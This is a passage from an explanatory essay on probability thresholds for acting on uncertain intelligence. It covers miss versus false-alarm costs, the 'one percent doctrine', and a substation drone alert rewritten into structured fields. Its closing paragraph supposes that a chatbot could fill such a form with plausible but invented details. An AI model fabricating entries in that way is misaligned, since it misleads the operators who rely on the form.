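If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for acting is 1 / (1 + 99), or 1%. This assumes that acting always prevents the harm. If it works only half the time, the benefit halves and the threshold rises to about 2%.

Each possible action has its own probability threshold. Reading the intelligence behind the report on the Chinese ship would have taken an hour or so, so almost any suspicion was enough to justify it. Boarding the ship by mistake could have led to fighting with China. If officials had judged a mistaken boarding four times as bad as letting the cargo through, they would have needed a probability above 4 / (4 + 1), or 80%, that the cargo was aboard. The same report could therefore justify reading the intelligence but be far too weak to justify boarding the ship.

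The journalist Ron Suskind's *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006) attributes a different rule to Dick Cheney, the American vice-president. If there was a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, the government had to respond as if it were certain. The formula partly supports him, because a nuclear attack would do so much harm that even a 1% chance justifies a great deal of effort, but it does not support treating 1% as 100%. Certainty would justify actions that are wrong when 99 of every 100 suspects are innocent, and officials who forget the chance was only 1% have no reason to look for evidence that would clear a suspect.

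A well-meaning analyst can report a 1% chance of attack as 30% because an attack would be terrible and they want somebody to take it seriously. The reader, who already knows how terrible it would be, then allows for that severity again and may order something drastic. It is safer for the analyst to report 1% and for the decision-maker to openly set the threshold for acting.

Setting the threshold openly also shows whose harms the calculation includes. A school district that fears missing a gun may count a false alarm as a few wasted minutes of police time, but the four students at Kenwood would have rated the harm higher. Many people would reject the formula altogether for lethal strikes, since under the laws of war a commander may not attack a probable civilian merely because sparing an enemy would have serious consequences. The formula is better suited to actions that people can undo.

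### An alert rewritten

Suppose a camera at an electricity substation sends this message to the control room: "Hostile drone over transformers. Confidence 97%." The system has detected an object and identified it as a drone, but it labels the drone hostile only because somebody configured it to label every drone in that area hostile.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Observation | An object about 60 cm across arrived from the east at 21:14 and has hovered 40 metres above the transformers for four minutes |
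| Identification | A drone with four rotors, 97%. In last year's check of this camera, about 97 of every 100 such labels were correct. Owner unknown |
| Rival explanations | A contractor inspecting the equipment; a hobbyist filming; a drone that has lost its radio link; somebody scouting the site; an attack |
| Missing evidence | The camera cannot see the underside, so it may be carrying something. Nobody has checked tonight's list of contractors |
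| Probability of hostile intent | No figure for this drone. Staff traced none of the last 400 drones that hovered here to an attack |
| What would change the answer | A contractor's booking would make an attack much less likely. A visible load, a second drone or a cut in the fence would make one more likely |

The 97% now refers only to whether the object is a drone. The system gives no estimate of intent because it has no examples of attacks from which to learn how attackers fly. Giving no estimate differs from giving a probability of 50%, just as a wide gap between belief and plausibility differs from evenly balanced evidence. The 400 earlier flights do give a rough upper limit on the share of hovering drones that are part of an attack. If that share were 0.75%, or one in 133, there would be only about a 5% chance of seeing no attacks in 400 flights, so the true share is probably lower.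 The limit holds only if this drone resembles the earlier ones and staff recognised any attack that occurred.

If missing an attack would be 10,000 times as bad as sending a guard to look, sending one is worthwhile when the probability of an attack is above about 0.01%, and the control room cannot rule out a probability that high from the record. Jamming the drone's radio could bring it down on the transformers or a passer-by. If missing an attack would be only 50 times as bad as jamming the drone, the threshold is about 2%, so the operator should not jam it without new evidence. Checking the list of contractors is the quickest step.

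An operator with a missile on the way cannot read six fields, and a crew in a gunfight, like that of the Vincennes, would have had trouble doing so. For urgent cases the first line could be "Drone over transformers, purpose unknown, contractor list not checked". This takes hardly longer to read than the original and includes a check the operator can make. Navies and police forces could test in exercises whether crews given that line make fewer mistakes than crews given the word "hostile", and whether they react too slowly to real attacks.

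A better form will not help if nobody checks the entries. The report on the Chinese ship was in the proper format, and a chatbot could fill in all six fields of this form with plausible but invented details. Each entry therefore needs a link to the footage, list or document it came from, and a note of whether a person has opened that source.
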